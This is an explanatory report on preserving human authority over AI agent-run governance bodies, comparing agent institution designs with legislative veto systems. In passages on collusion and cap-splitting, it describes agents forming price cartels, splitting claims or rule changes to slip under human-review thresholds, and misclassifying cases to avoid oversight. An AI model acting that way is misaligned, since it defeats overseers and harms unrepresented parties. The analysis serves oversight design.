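# Preserving final human authority over agent-run governance bodies

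## Agent-run governance bodies and the forms of human authority over them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over several steps on behalf of a person or an organisation. A purchasing agent, for example, might look for suppliers, agree a price, pay, and check the delivery, while its owner sees only the result. An agent-run body is an institution in which AI agents make rules, settle disputes or impose sanctions that bind other agents or people. Humans have final authority over such a body when identified people can overrule, stop or replace it, and no agent can overrule them.

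Few agent-run bodies hold real power in late 2026. Researchers have published designs and run simulations, but most of what anyone knows about keeping final authority with humans comes from older institutions: legislatures that let agencies write rules, courts that review private arbitration, exchanges that halt trading, and blockchain projects whose members vote on code changes. Agents can decide faster and in greater volume, so an agent-run body can issue more decisions in a day than its human supervisors can read.

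### Why agents that deal with one another need rules

The word "agent" had a technical meaning in computer science long before language models. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) cites a 1995 definition that required an agent to be autonomous, reactive, proactive and socially able. Social ability makes governance relevant. For example, a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent may share control of one heating system, have partly different goals for it, and come from vendors that know nothing of each other.

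Agents with separate objectives need shared rules about which actions they may take and what information they can see, a way to adjudicate conflicts, and consequences for violations. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a software team of planner, executor and reviewer agents, which all serve one goal, with profit-seeking agents in a market, which can ignore or undermine what the market's operator wants.

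Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that institutions are needed even when each agent is well behaved. For example, agents that set prices can form a cartel at customers' expense even if each serves its owner faithfully. They propose using sanctions to change each agent's incentives. Let u(a) be an agent's payoff when everyone follows the plan a that is best for the group, and u(a′) its payoff when it alone deviates. A self-interested agent deviates if the difference Δu = u(a′) − u(a) is positive. A sanction S for deviating that is larger than the largest Δu in the group makes compliance the better choice for every agent.

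The formula assumes that every violation is detected. If monitoring catches only half of them, the sanction has to be twice as large to deter an agent that weighs expected gains. The proof also covers only an agent that deviates alone, whereas collusion involves several agents acting together, so the case for sanctions against cartels rests more on simulation than on the proof. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion paper with the same main title, reports such a simulation, in which sellers compete by choosing how much to supply. Sanctions at run time reduced collusive division of the market compared with both no governance and a ban written into the agents' prompts.

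### Legislating, adjudicating, enforcing

A governance body does three kinds of work. It legislates when it makes or changes a general rule, adjudicates when it decides whether someone broke a rule or who owes what to whom, and enforces when it puts that decision into effect. Agents can do all or part of this work, and the published designs divide it differently.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. A machine-readable document, the manifest, lists the forbidden actions. Two components enforce it: the Oracle checks logs of actions and messages against the manifest, and the Controller applies sanctions. In the most detailed version of the graph, an offender moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can return to active from each penalty. The graph stays fixed while the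 agents run, so the rules are made beforehand and only judging and punishing happen at machine speed.

In the design proposed in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents deliberate and vote on rules, then publish them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written. Ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans adjudicate. Every agent can be traced to a responsible owner. Humans also write foundational contracts, which rank above the agents' contracts and which only humans can amend. They set the terms on which the system evaluates agents, such as minimum stakes and the thresholds at which software freezes suspect activity. A related design, in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), gives a human committee and a written charter priority over rules that the agents have agreed among themselves.

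These proposals rest on incompatible assumptions. Ruan and Zhang expect that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a whole will behave acceptably. In the cartel example, however, owners whose agents collude are making money and have little reason to complain, and the people who pay the higher prices own none of the agents. Accountability to owners therefore needs to be supplemented by some human authority that also answers to outsiders.

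A body can also choose whether to enforce its rules by making violations impossible or by punishing them afterwards, a distinction Ghoroghi takes from older research on multi-agent systems. For example, software that checks an agent's commands to a boiler can block a harmful one. But the software may also block a legitimate command by mistake, and the affected party then needs a way to contest the decision. Ghoroghi therefore treats the checking software as another institution that needs audit and appeal.

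### What exists by late 2026

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) is the most systematic search for working bodies. It uses the sociology of Talcott Parsons to list sixteen institutions that a society of agents should have, including a legislature, a judiciary and an enforcement arm. Ruan counts an institution as operative if membership carries verifiable consequences, if it can change its own rules by a documented procedure, and if non-compliance brings enforced consequences. Ruan broke the sixteen institutions into 64 functions, surveyed more than fifty projects around OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, and found 12 of the 64 functions.

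The survey found limited enforcement, mainly malware scanning and the automatic hiding of suspect add-ons, and no judiciary. The closest thing to a legislature was MoltDAO, a hackathon-stage project in which humans and agents submit proposals and vote with digital dollars. The survey relies on public documents up to March 2026, so it could have missed private arrangements and anything newer. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, which is developing an architecture to fill the governance gaps the survey identifies, although two raters scored the functions independently and largely agreed.

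Announcements of agent-run governance bodies are easier to find than working examples. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent presents a "complete legal system" for its peers. In this system, a contract holds the disputed payment, and arbitrators put up collateral and divide the money. The agent's own announcement is weak evidence that the system ever decided a case. AgentCity has a pre-registered plan for an experiment on 50 to 1,000 agents but, according to a later paper on agent law-making, no completed evaluation. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system qualifies as an agent society under their demanding standard, which requires separate objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale.

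### An experiment in which agents wrote the law

That later paper, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026), is the best evidence so far on how agents legislate. It extends GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a fishery. Five agents fish one lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the lake can yield 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35. A harsher game sets the capacity at 65, which leaves no surplus over the twelve rounds. The harshest sets it at 56, which yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents.

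After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. Laws can cap catches, set penalties, move savings or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the lake and returns faulty ones for up to two repairs. The agents then see a one-sentence summary with a list of immediate effects, and vote. A law with a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it. Eight language models each played five runs of every version, so each row below covers 40 runs. Intact survival means the group reached round twelve and nobody starved; expelled members do not count against it.

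| Game | Who makes law | Intact survival | Laws enacted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Nobody | 52.5% | none |
| Abundance | Majority vote | 75.0% | 5.7 |
| No slack | Nobody | 5.0% | none |
| No slack | Majority vote | 5.0% | 3.9 |
| Scarcity | Nobody | 0.0% | none |
| Scarcity | Majority vote | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| Scarcity | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 10.6 |
| Scarcity | Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 5.0 |
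| Scarcity | One agent decides | 15.0% | 3.3 |

The gain under abundance is only suggestive, with a p-value of .035 that rises to .211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm ran. Under scarcity, majority law-making made no significant difference. The agents drafted laws that would have cut the group to a size the lake could feed, but voted them down. Across the three games, the agents passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named a victim.

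Rehm had language models vote on two versions of an expulsion law that differed only in timing. Immediate expulsion, where the preview named the victim, received 8.3% of votes in favour, while expulsion in a later round, where the preview showed no effect yet, received 54.7%. Replacing the summary with the full source code lowered approval of both versions, but the gap remained, even though most voters described the coming expulsion in their own words. One law that passed under scarcity was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked members by length of service. People may read a ballot differently, but a human who approves rules from a summary and a preview could also miss effects that depend on a later condition.

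No human took part in the runs. Rehm fixed the only human control in advance: the checker would reject any law that created resources, overdrew the treasury or expelled the last remaining agent.

### Human controls along the life of a decision

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. Economists have modelled how a subordinate who knows more than the superior can hold real authority while the superior holds formal authority. An agent-run body that works faster than its supervisors can read is an extreme case of this.

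Humans can intervene at several points, from when a body receives its powers to when its decision has been fully carried out. The controls differ both in what humans must do and in what happens if they do nothing.

| Stage | Control | What humans do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Reserved matters: decisions the body may not take | Write the list and the means of enforcing it | The limit holds |
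| At the decision | Ratification | Approve each rule | The rule never takes effect |
| At the decision | Veto | Reject a rule within a set period | The rule takes effect |
| Before execution | Timelock: code that forces a delay | Cancel the change during the delay | The change goes through |
| After execution | Appeal | Hear a complaint against a ruling | The ruling stands |
| After execution | Sunset clause: an expiry date | Vote to renew the rule | The rule lapses |
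| At any time | Emergency stop | Halt the body or part of it | The body carries on |

Reserved matters, ratification and sunset clauses constrain the body even when its supervisors are asleep, overworked or indifferent. But if supervisors don't act, ratification requirements stall business and sunset clauses let good rules expire. How much harm this does depends on the reversion point, which is whatever applies when a proposal fails or a rule lapses. Veto, delay, appeal and the emergency stop impose little burden until someone uses them, but each depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Humans can inspect the body's work on their own initiative, which political scientists call police-patrol oversight, or wait for affected parties to complain, which they call fire-alarm oversight.

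The published designs combine controls. AgentCity's foundational contracts set limits in advance, the human committee with its charter can override a rule that agents have already agreed on, and Ruan suggests human oversight panels above agent arbitration. None of the three designs comes with evidence that its humans could keep up with the agents.

### A marketplace with twenty supervisors

A hypothetical marketplace, where businesses send AI agents to buy and sell services, illustrates the problem of human supervisors keeping up with agent-run bodies. A panel of agents decides 10,000 disputes a day, and a council of agents makes 200 changes a week to the marketplace's rules. Twenty humans supervise both bodies, and each has six hours a day for review. All the figures are assumptions, and for simplicity staffing is the same every day of the week.

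The supervisors have a combined 120 hours a day for review. If they spent all of it on disputes, they would have 43 seconds for each, too little to read both sides of a contested delivery. If they spent all of it on rule changes, they would have 4.2 hours for each. Spending one hour on each rule change would take 200 of their 840 weekly hours and leave 33 seconds per dispute. They could therefore approve the council's rule changes one at a time, but not the panel's dispute decisions.

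Even the council's share could grow. In the fishery under scarcity, extended reasoning raised the number of enacted laws from 3.7 to 10.6 per run, mostly because the agents passed more of what they drafted; the number of proposals hardly changed. A five-agent fishery is a poor guide to the output of a marketplace, but the same proportional rise would take the council to about 570 changes a week, and spending an hour on each would fill two thirds of the supervisors' time. If the supervisors then fell behind, a ratification rule would delay the changes they hadn't read, while a veto rule would let those changes take effect.

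## Limits on what an agent body may decide

The marketplace's twenty supervisors cannot read 10,000 disputes a day, so they have to settle in advance which decisions the agents may make without them. They can list the body's granted powers and leave everything else to humans, or they can list reserved matters that the body may not decide and let it handle the rest.

The choice between listing an agent body's powers and listing the matters reserved for humans is most important in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a seller asks the dispute panel to order a rival to delete an AI model trained on the seller's data. If the supervisors granted the panel only "disputes over payment and delivery", it has to decline, and the claim waits for a human. If they instead reserved only awards above $5,000 for humans, the panel can issue the order itself. A list of granted powers therefore delays decisions the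 drafters overlooked, but keeps them under human control.

Broad wording narrows the difference between listing the subjects a body may decide and listing those it may not. The Scottish Parliament may legislate on subjects that the Scotland Act 1998 does not reserve, while the Welsh assembly could legislate only on listed subjects until 2018. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court considered a Welsh bill on farm workers' wages. Agriculture was on the list, but employment was neither on it nor among the exceptions. The court upheld the bill because it related to agriculture, even though it could also count as employment law.

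AI agents often receive their powers in even looser terms. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, delegate to other agents or act without reporting back. A safer design for an agent-run body combines the two lists. Humans grant the body authority over specific subjects, then reserve the most consequential decisions within them for themselves.

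### Which decisions to reserve

Value at stake is the easiest criterion to apply, because software can read an amount. The threshold has to be high enough that the supervisors can decide every dispute reserved for them. The marketplace's supervisors have about 91 hours a day left for disputes after spending an hour on each rule change. If a reserved dispute takes half an hour, they can decide about 180 a day, so the panel has to decide more than 98% of disputes. Money can also be a poor measure of importance. A ruling on a $50 order might establish that late delivery cancels payment, and the panel would then apply that rule to thousands of other orders.

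An agent body might also be barred from making irreversible decisions. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a proposal on a European Commission forum, sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, how large their consequences are, how far they express who the user is, and whether a human has time to review them. It would reserve binding contracts, legal filings and large irrevocable payments for humans, even if the user had agreed to delegate them. Some decisions become irreversible only with time. For example, the marketplace can reverse a payment while it still holds the money, but not once the payee has withdrawn it.

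An agent body's decisions need limits when they affect people whom no agent represents, because agreement among the agents doesn't show that those people will be unharmed. In Ghoroghi's design for an office building, agents can negotiate over temperature, but no agreement may let an occupied room exceed 28°C. This limit protects occupants who have no part in the negotiation, including those more vulnerable to heat. As in the earlier cartel example, those who profit from an agreement will not report the harm it does, so humans may have to keep whole subjects for themselves to decide, such as any rule about prices.

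The limit on changes to the body's own powers protects all the other limits, because a spending cap does not bind a council that can raise it. This limit must also cover indirect changes, such as redefining how the marketplace values a claim or choosing who holds the passwords. Ghoroghi requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human sign-off before anyone changes a fundamental rule. Agents can adjust an ordinary rule by consent and a log entry. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that humans must also define the agents' objectives and lead the audits.

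Valente adds the creation of new agents to the reserved list and wants explicit human approval each time. Agents may launch helpers for routine subtasks, so this rule could produce many approval requests, and Valente warns elsewhere in the proposal that people who face constant requests stop reading them. Helpers could instead be limited to the permissions of the agent that launched them and count towards its caps.

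### Who decides whether a case falls inside the limit

If the panel sorts its own cases, it can keep one meant for humans by describing it as a different kind of case. If humans sort the cases, they must again read 10,000 a day. Arbitration, in which parties take a dispute to private judges, has long faced the same difficulty. Usually, the tribunal rules first on its own jurisdiction, a power lawyers call competence-competence, and a court makes the final decision on it.

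Under Article 16 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, a party that thinks the tribunal has no jurisdiction must object by the time it files its defence. The tribunal can rule on the objection at once or in its final award. If it rules at once that it has jurisdiction, the party has 30 days to ask a court to decide, and nobody can appeal the court's decision. The tribunal may continue in the meantime and issue an award. If the tribunal rules on the objection only in the award, the party can ask a court to set the award aside.

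Courts differ in how much weight they give a tribunal's ruling on its own jurisdiction. In *Dallah v Pakistan* (2010), arbitrators in Paris had held that an arbitration agreement bound Pakistan's government, which had never signed it. The UK Supreme Court examined the question afresh, gave the arbitrators' view no legal or evidential value, and refused to enforce the award. For arbitrations seated in England, the Arbitration Act 2025 now discourages a full rehearing when a party has already argued the point before the tribunal.

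In the United States, parties to an arbitration agreement can let the arbitrators make the final decision on their own jurisdiction. The Supreme Court held in *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995) that courts decide jurisdiction independently unless the parties clearly and unmistakably agreed otherwise. In *Henry Schein v. Archer & White* (2019), it held that if they did, a court may not decide the question even when the argument for arbitration is "wholly groundless". An agent-run body with such a clause in its charter would make the final decision on its own limits, so a charter meant to preserve human authority has to name the court or people who can overrule the body on those limits.

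Arbitration's solution also works only if someone objects. If two colluding sellers both want the panel to take their case, neither will challenge its jurisdiction. The marketplace panel also decides 300,000 disputes in 30 days, so a mistaken reading of its limits that affected 1% of them would produce 3,000 unauthorised decisions before the deadline for challenging the first one. Supervisors could reduce both risks by checking a random sample of the cases the panel accepted, and by suspending every case that depends on a particular reading as soon as someone challenges that reading.

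### Splitting a large decision into small ones

Suppose humans must decide any award above $5,000. A buyer's agent seeks a $60,000 refund for a year of failed services, so the claim should go to a human. If the agent instead files twelve monthly claims of $5,000, the agent panel may pay every one. A cap on each award does not limit the total. At 10,000 disputes a day, the panel could award up to $50 million a day without exceeding the cap.

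A cap on the running total closes most of the gap. The table shows how much the buyer could collect without a human decision if the panel accepted every claim.

| Caps in force | Paid on the first day | Paid in the end |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per award | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, plus $20,000 between the same two owners in any 30 days | $20,000 | $60,000, after about 60 days |
| The same, plus $20,000 per contract | $20,000 | $20,000 |

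The 30-day cap only slows the buyer down, because the agent can file four more claims once the first four drop out of the count. The per-contract cap permanently blocks a fifth claim unless a human approves it.

Whether the cap works depends on how the total is counted. Each owner has to have a single total, since a buyer with twelve agents would otherwise have twelve allowances. The total has to cover any 30 consecutive days, since one that resets each calendar month would let the panel pay $20,000 on the last day of one month and $20,000 the next morning. Money also has to be set aside before each decision. Otherwise, if the total is $16,000 and two panels read it at the same moment, each can award $4,000 believing it has exactly reached the cap, and together they exceed it.

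The law deals with splitting in two other ways. US law makes it an offence to break up a cash transaction to avoid a bank's report to the authorities, and the offence requires proof of that purpose. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer may not divide a purchase if the effect is to exempt it from the tender rules, unless the buyer has objective reasons. An effect-based rule suits agents better, because their intentions are hard to prove and several agents can produce a large total without planning to.

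Agents can split rule changes into small steps, just as they can split spending. A council that may make "minor" rule changes could cut the humans' 14-day veto period by one day every week, and each cut would look minor compared with the one before. Humans can prevent this by measuring every change against the version they last approved. For individual users, Valente proposes an index of how much decision-making has passed to the agent over the whole history of use, because many small actions can add up without triggering an alert. The index is still a proposal for regulators.

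### Written limits and withheld permissions

A supervisor can write "do not award more than $5,000" in the panel's instructions, or set up the payment account so that larger transfers need a human's signature. The written rule works only if the agents follow it. In the collusion simulation described earlier, sellers with a ban in their prompts colluded more than sellers who faced sanctions. The signature requirement limits payments even if the agents ignore their instructions, as long as they cannot change the account settings or find another way to pay.

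Ghoroghi's hypothetical building shows how a withheld permission might work. The electricity grid's agent asks for a cut of 120 kilowatts on a summer afternoon. The building operator's agent offers 150, because a larger cut earns more, and proposes to weaken the cooling. Every command must pass through checking software, which predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. Because the top floor could reach 28.5°C, the software blocks the command within four seconds. The operator's agent then offers 120 kilowatts and cools the building beforehand. This lowers the worst case to 27.9°C, and the software allows the command.

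The margin of error matters as much as the ceiling. Ghoroghi calls the one-degree figure illustrative and notes that real margins are commonly larger. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the software would have refused the second command too. Whoever sets the margin can therefore change the effective limit without changing the written rule, which is a reason to make the margin a reserved matter.

Blocking works for limits that software can check in time. In the same design, software blocks breaches of the heat ceiling because the harm is immediate and falls on people who cannot renegotiate. Carbon emissions are only audited later, since one afternoon's emissions are small and the forecast is uncertain. Software can check an award against a $5,000 limit, but it cannot reliably tell whether a ruling will hurt people outside the marketplace. Agents may also get around a limit on their permissions.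 For example, a panel that cannot transfer $60,000 itself could order the losing party to pay it.

### What the law already reserves for humans

Three laws already require a human role in some automated decisions. Each could apply to an agent-run body, though none was written for one.

| Law | What it covers | What it demands of the human | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Intervene if the person asks, where the decision rests on a contract or consent | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
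| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Monitor the system, with the ability to override and stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities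 have advised that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The article protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the weighting as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap, because SCHUFA would owe her no explanation if its customers made the decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

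The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument, as the National Law Review reports. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering or ending a contract. The case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether national law provides a valid exception. By the same reasoning, an agent panel that only issues recommendations may still be making the decision if the marketplace's staff nearly always adopt them.

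Article 22 could change under a European Commission proposal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider GDPR reform, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

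Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a human to make or approve each decision, except that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps courts apply the law and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, so it could cover an agent arbitration panel.

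These duties were due to apply from August 2026. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them so that the necessary standards and support would be in place first. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to SCL's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Valente objects that Article 14 assumes that a human reviews a recommendation before acting on it, whereas an agent acts first. The objection has merit for payments that clear in seconds, but the duty to let humans intervene and stop the system also covers agents.

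California's law comes closest to reserving a decision for humans. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a term the law does not define, a human must corroborate the decision. If the human cannot, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and name a human contact. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

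The human may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, although the employee's file shows protected leave. A reviewer who opens the file will catch the mistake, but one who checks only the timecards will find the same absences. The law sets no minimum review time or caseload limit and requires no training, even though human reviewers often miss errors.

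The law is also narrower than the version California's governor vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the vetoed bill covered independent contractors and most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. The law that passed therefore probably would not apply to an agent-run body that expelled a self-employed seller from a marketplace.

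## How legislatures review and veto delegated rules

Even when some matters are reserved for humans, an agent council can still make bad rules within its remit. Legislatures face the same problem when they delegate rule-making to ministers and agencies. Ministers and agencies work faster than a legislature and know more about their subjects, so the legislature lets them write the detailed rules but keeps the power to reject them.

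| | UK, negative procedure | UK, affirmative procedure | US, Congressional Review Act | EU, delegated acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | A minister | A minister | A federal agency | The European Commission |
| When it takes effect | On the date it states, by convention at least 21 days after Parliament receives it | After both Houses approve it | On the date it states; major rules normally wait at least 60 days | After the objection period |
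| Who can stop it | Either House | Either House | Both chambers with the president | The European Parliament or the Council of member states |
| By what majority | Simple majority of votes cast | Simple majority of votes cast | Simple majority in each chamber, or two thirds if the president refuses to sign | More than half of all members in Parliament; a qualified majority in the Council |
| By when | 40 days | No general deadline | 60 legislative days | Usually two months, which either institution can extend by two |

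The affirmative procedure is a form of ratification, while the other three give legislators a veto.

### Statutory instruments in the United Kingdom

A statutory instrument is a law that a minister makes under powers in an Act of Parliament. Parliament received about 18 a week in the 2023–24 session, according to the *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (Matthew England, 2024) from the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament. About three quarters of instruments follow the negative procedure, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. Under this procedure, the minister signs the instrument into law, and it remains law unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks.

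Most other instruments follow the affirmative procedure, under which the minister normally cannot sign until both Houses have approved the draft. Some Acts let the minister sign first in an emergency, as happened with coronavirus lockdown rules, but the instrument then lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Instruments on tax and spending usually go to the House of Commons alone. Neither House can normally amend an instrument, so members who dislike one paragraph must accept or reject the whole text, which favours whoever drafted it.

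The UK Parliament almost never rejects a delegated rule, or statutory instrument. In *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016), the House of Lords Constitution Committee counted 17 rejections among nearly 170,000 instruments over 65 years, or about one in 10,000. Many of those instruments never needed Parliament's consent, so a fairer figure is five rejections among some 23,000 that ministers put before Parliament from 1997 to early 2016, or about one in 4,600. Some of the older rejections were not government defeats, since an official list in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings, includes six cases in which the government itself asked the Commons to reject the instrument.

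The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979, apparently because of confusion on the government benches. The Lords last withheld approval in 2015. In February 2026, the Lords voted 295 to 62 against a member's motion to stop regulations on interference with key national infrastructure (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026).

Opponents of an instrument often cannot get a vote. Any MP can propose to annul one, but the government controls most of the Commons' time and does not have to schedule a debate. In the 2016–17 session MPs challenged 21 of 537 negative instruments, according to the UK Parliament's *Sessional Returns*. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes two instruments whose deadlines passed in March 2023 before MPs had debated either. One governed trade with Northern Ireland, and the other blocked Scottish legislation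 on gender recognition. The Hansard Society found only one Commons debate between December 2019 and March 2023 on a negative instrument that MPs had challenged without the support of the Leader of the Opposition. The government has less control over the Lords' timetable, and such debates are fairly common there.

The affirmative procedure guarantees a vote but attracts little scrutiny. In the Commons, most of these instruments go to a committee of 16 to 18 MPs, usually without expertise in the subject, who meet for at most 90 minutes and often for much less. The full House then votes without debate. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, compared the lengths of debates and concluded that members probably give more meaningful scrutiny to instruments they choose to debate than to those the procedure requires them to debate. Debate length is a crude measure of scrutiny,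 but the finding suggests that legislators who must approve every rule may do so without much thought.

### From the legislative veto to the Congressional Review Act

The US Congress once had a simpler veto. From 1932 it wrote clauses into statutes that let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, block an executive decision without the president's signature. Under one of these "legislative vetoes", either chamber could reverse the Attorney General's decision to let a deportable person stay in the country on grounds of hardship. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, won permission to stay, but in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled it without debate or a recorded vote.

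In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not veto an executive decision on its own. The court treated the House's vote as legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, Congress can legislate only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. Justice White objected in dissent that the ruling undermined nearly 200 statutory provisions. He argued that Congress would have to choose between delegating less and losing control of what it delegated.

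Congress kept writing vetoes into law after the ruling. Louis Fisher, a specialist at Congress's research service, counted more than 200 new ones over the next decade, many of them to be used by the committees that set agency budgets. These vetoes have no legal force, but agencies often comply. In 1984 President Reagan indicated that his administration would not treat committee vetoes as binding, including one over NASA's spending. The House appropriations committee replied that it would repeal that veto, along with NASA's freedom to exceed its spending caps. NASA's head then promised in a letter not to exceed the caps without the committees' approval.

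The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created a veto that meets the constitutional test. An agency must submit each final rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Members then have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. If the Senate votes within its own 60 days, a minority cannot block the vote with a filibuster, which normally raises the threshold to 60 of 100 senators. The resolution takes effect only if the president signs it or two thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. After Congress overturns a rule, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it. Congress can use the Act only against rules, not against agency rulings in individual cases, as The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) points out.

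Agencies submitted 91,730 final rules between March 1996 and June 2025, according to *The Congressional Review Act* by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that counted them from GAO's database. Members of Congress had introduced more than 500 resolutions of disapproval by March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. By the end of April 2026, Congress had overturned at least 43 rules, fewer than one in 2,000. The table combines counts from the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) and GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*.

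| Years | President who signed | Rules overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | None | 0 |
| 2001–2002 | George W. Bush | 1 |
| 2003–2016 | None | 0 |
| 2017–2018 | Donald Trump | 16 |
| 2019–2020 | None | 0 |
| 2021–2022 | Joe Biden | 3 |
| 2023–2024 | None | 0 |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | 22 |
| January–April 2026 | Donald Trump | At least 1 |

The rejections cluster after a change of party in the White House because presidents rarely sign resolutions that reject their own administration's rules. Presidents have vetoed 17 resolutions of disapproval, and Biden vetoed 11 of those in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days end, the count restarts in the next session, so a new president and Congress can void rules from the last months of the old administration. A rule issued early in a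 president's term faces little risk of rejection.

Congress has recently used the Act more widely. In 2025 it voided federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards, although GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had said the waivers were not rules (E&E News, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*). In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's moves to subject the waivers to this procedure (Goldberg, *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*, 2026). In April 2026 Congress also overturned a land order from January 2023. The 60 days start when an agency submits a rule, not when it issues one, so an administration can expose a predecessor's old rule to the veto by submitting it years late.

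### Delegated acts in the European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows a law to give the European Commission power to supplement or amend that law's non-essential parts through "delegated acts". The law must settle the essential parts and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Before 2006, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could veto the Commission's secondary rules. Critics saw a democratic deficit, and the two institutions gained a veto in 2006 and a broader one in 2009, according to LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes*.

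The European Commission adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Under a typical clause, such as the one in *Delegated Acts and Implementing Measures*, either institution can block the act by objecting within a set period and giving its reasons. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. A law may also let either institution revoke the delegation itself, which ends the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

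The required majorities make objection difficult. An objection in Parliament needs votes from more than half of all its members, so absences and abstentions count in the Commission's favour. In July 2022, an objection to an act that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable needed 353 votes but received 278, with 328 against. In the Council, an objection needs a large share of both the member states and the EU's population.

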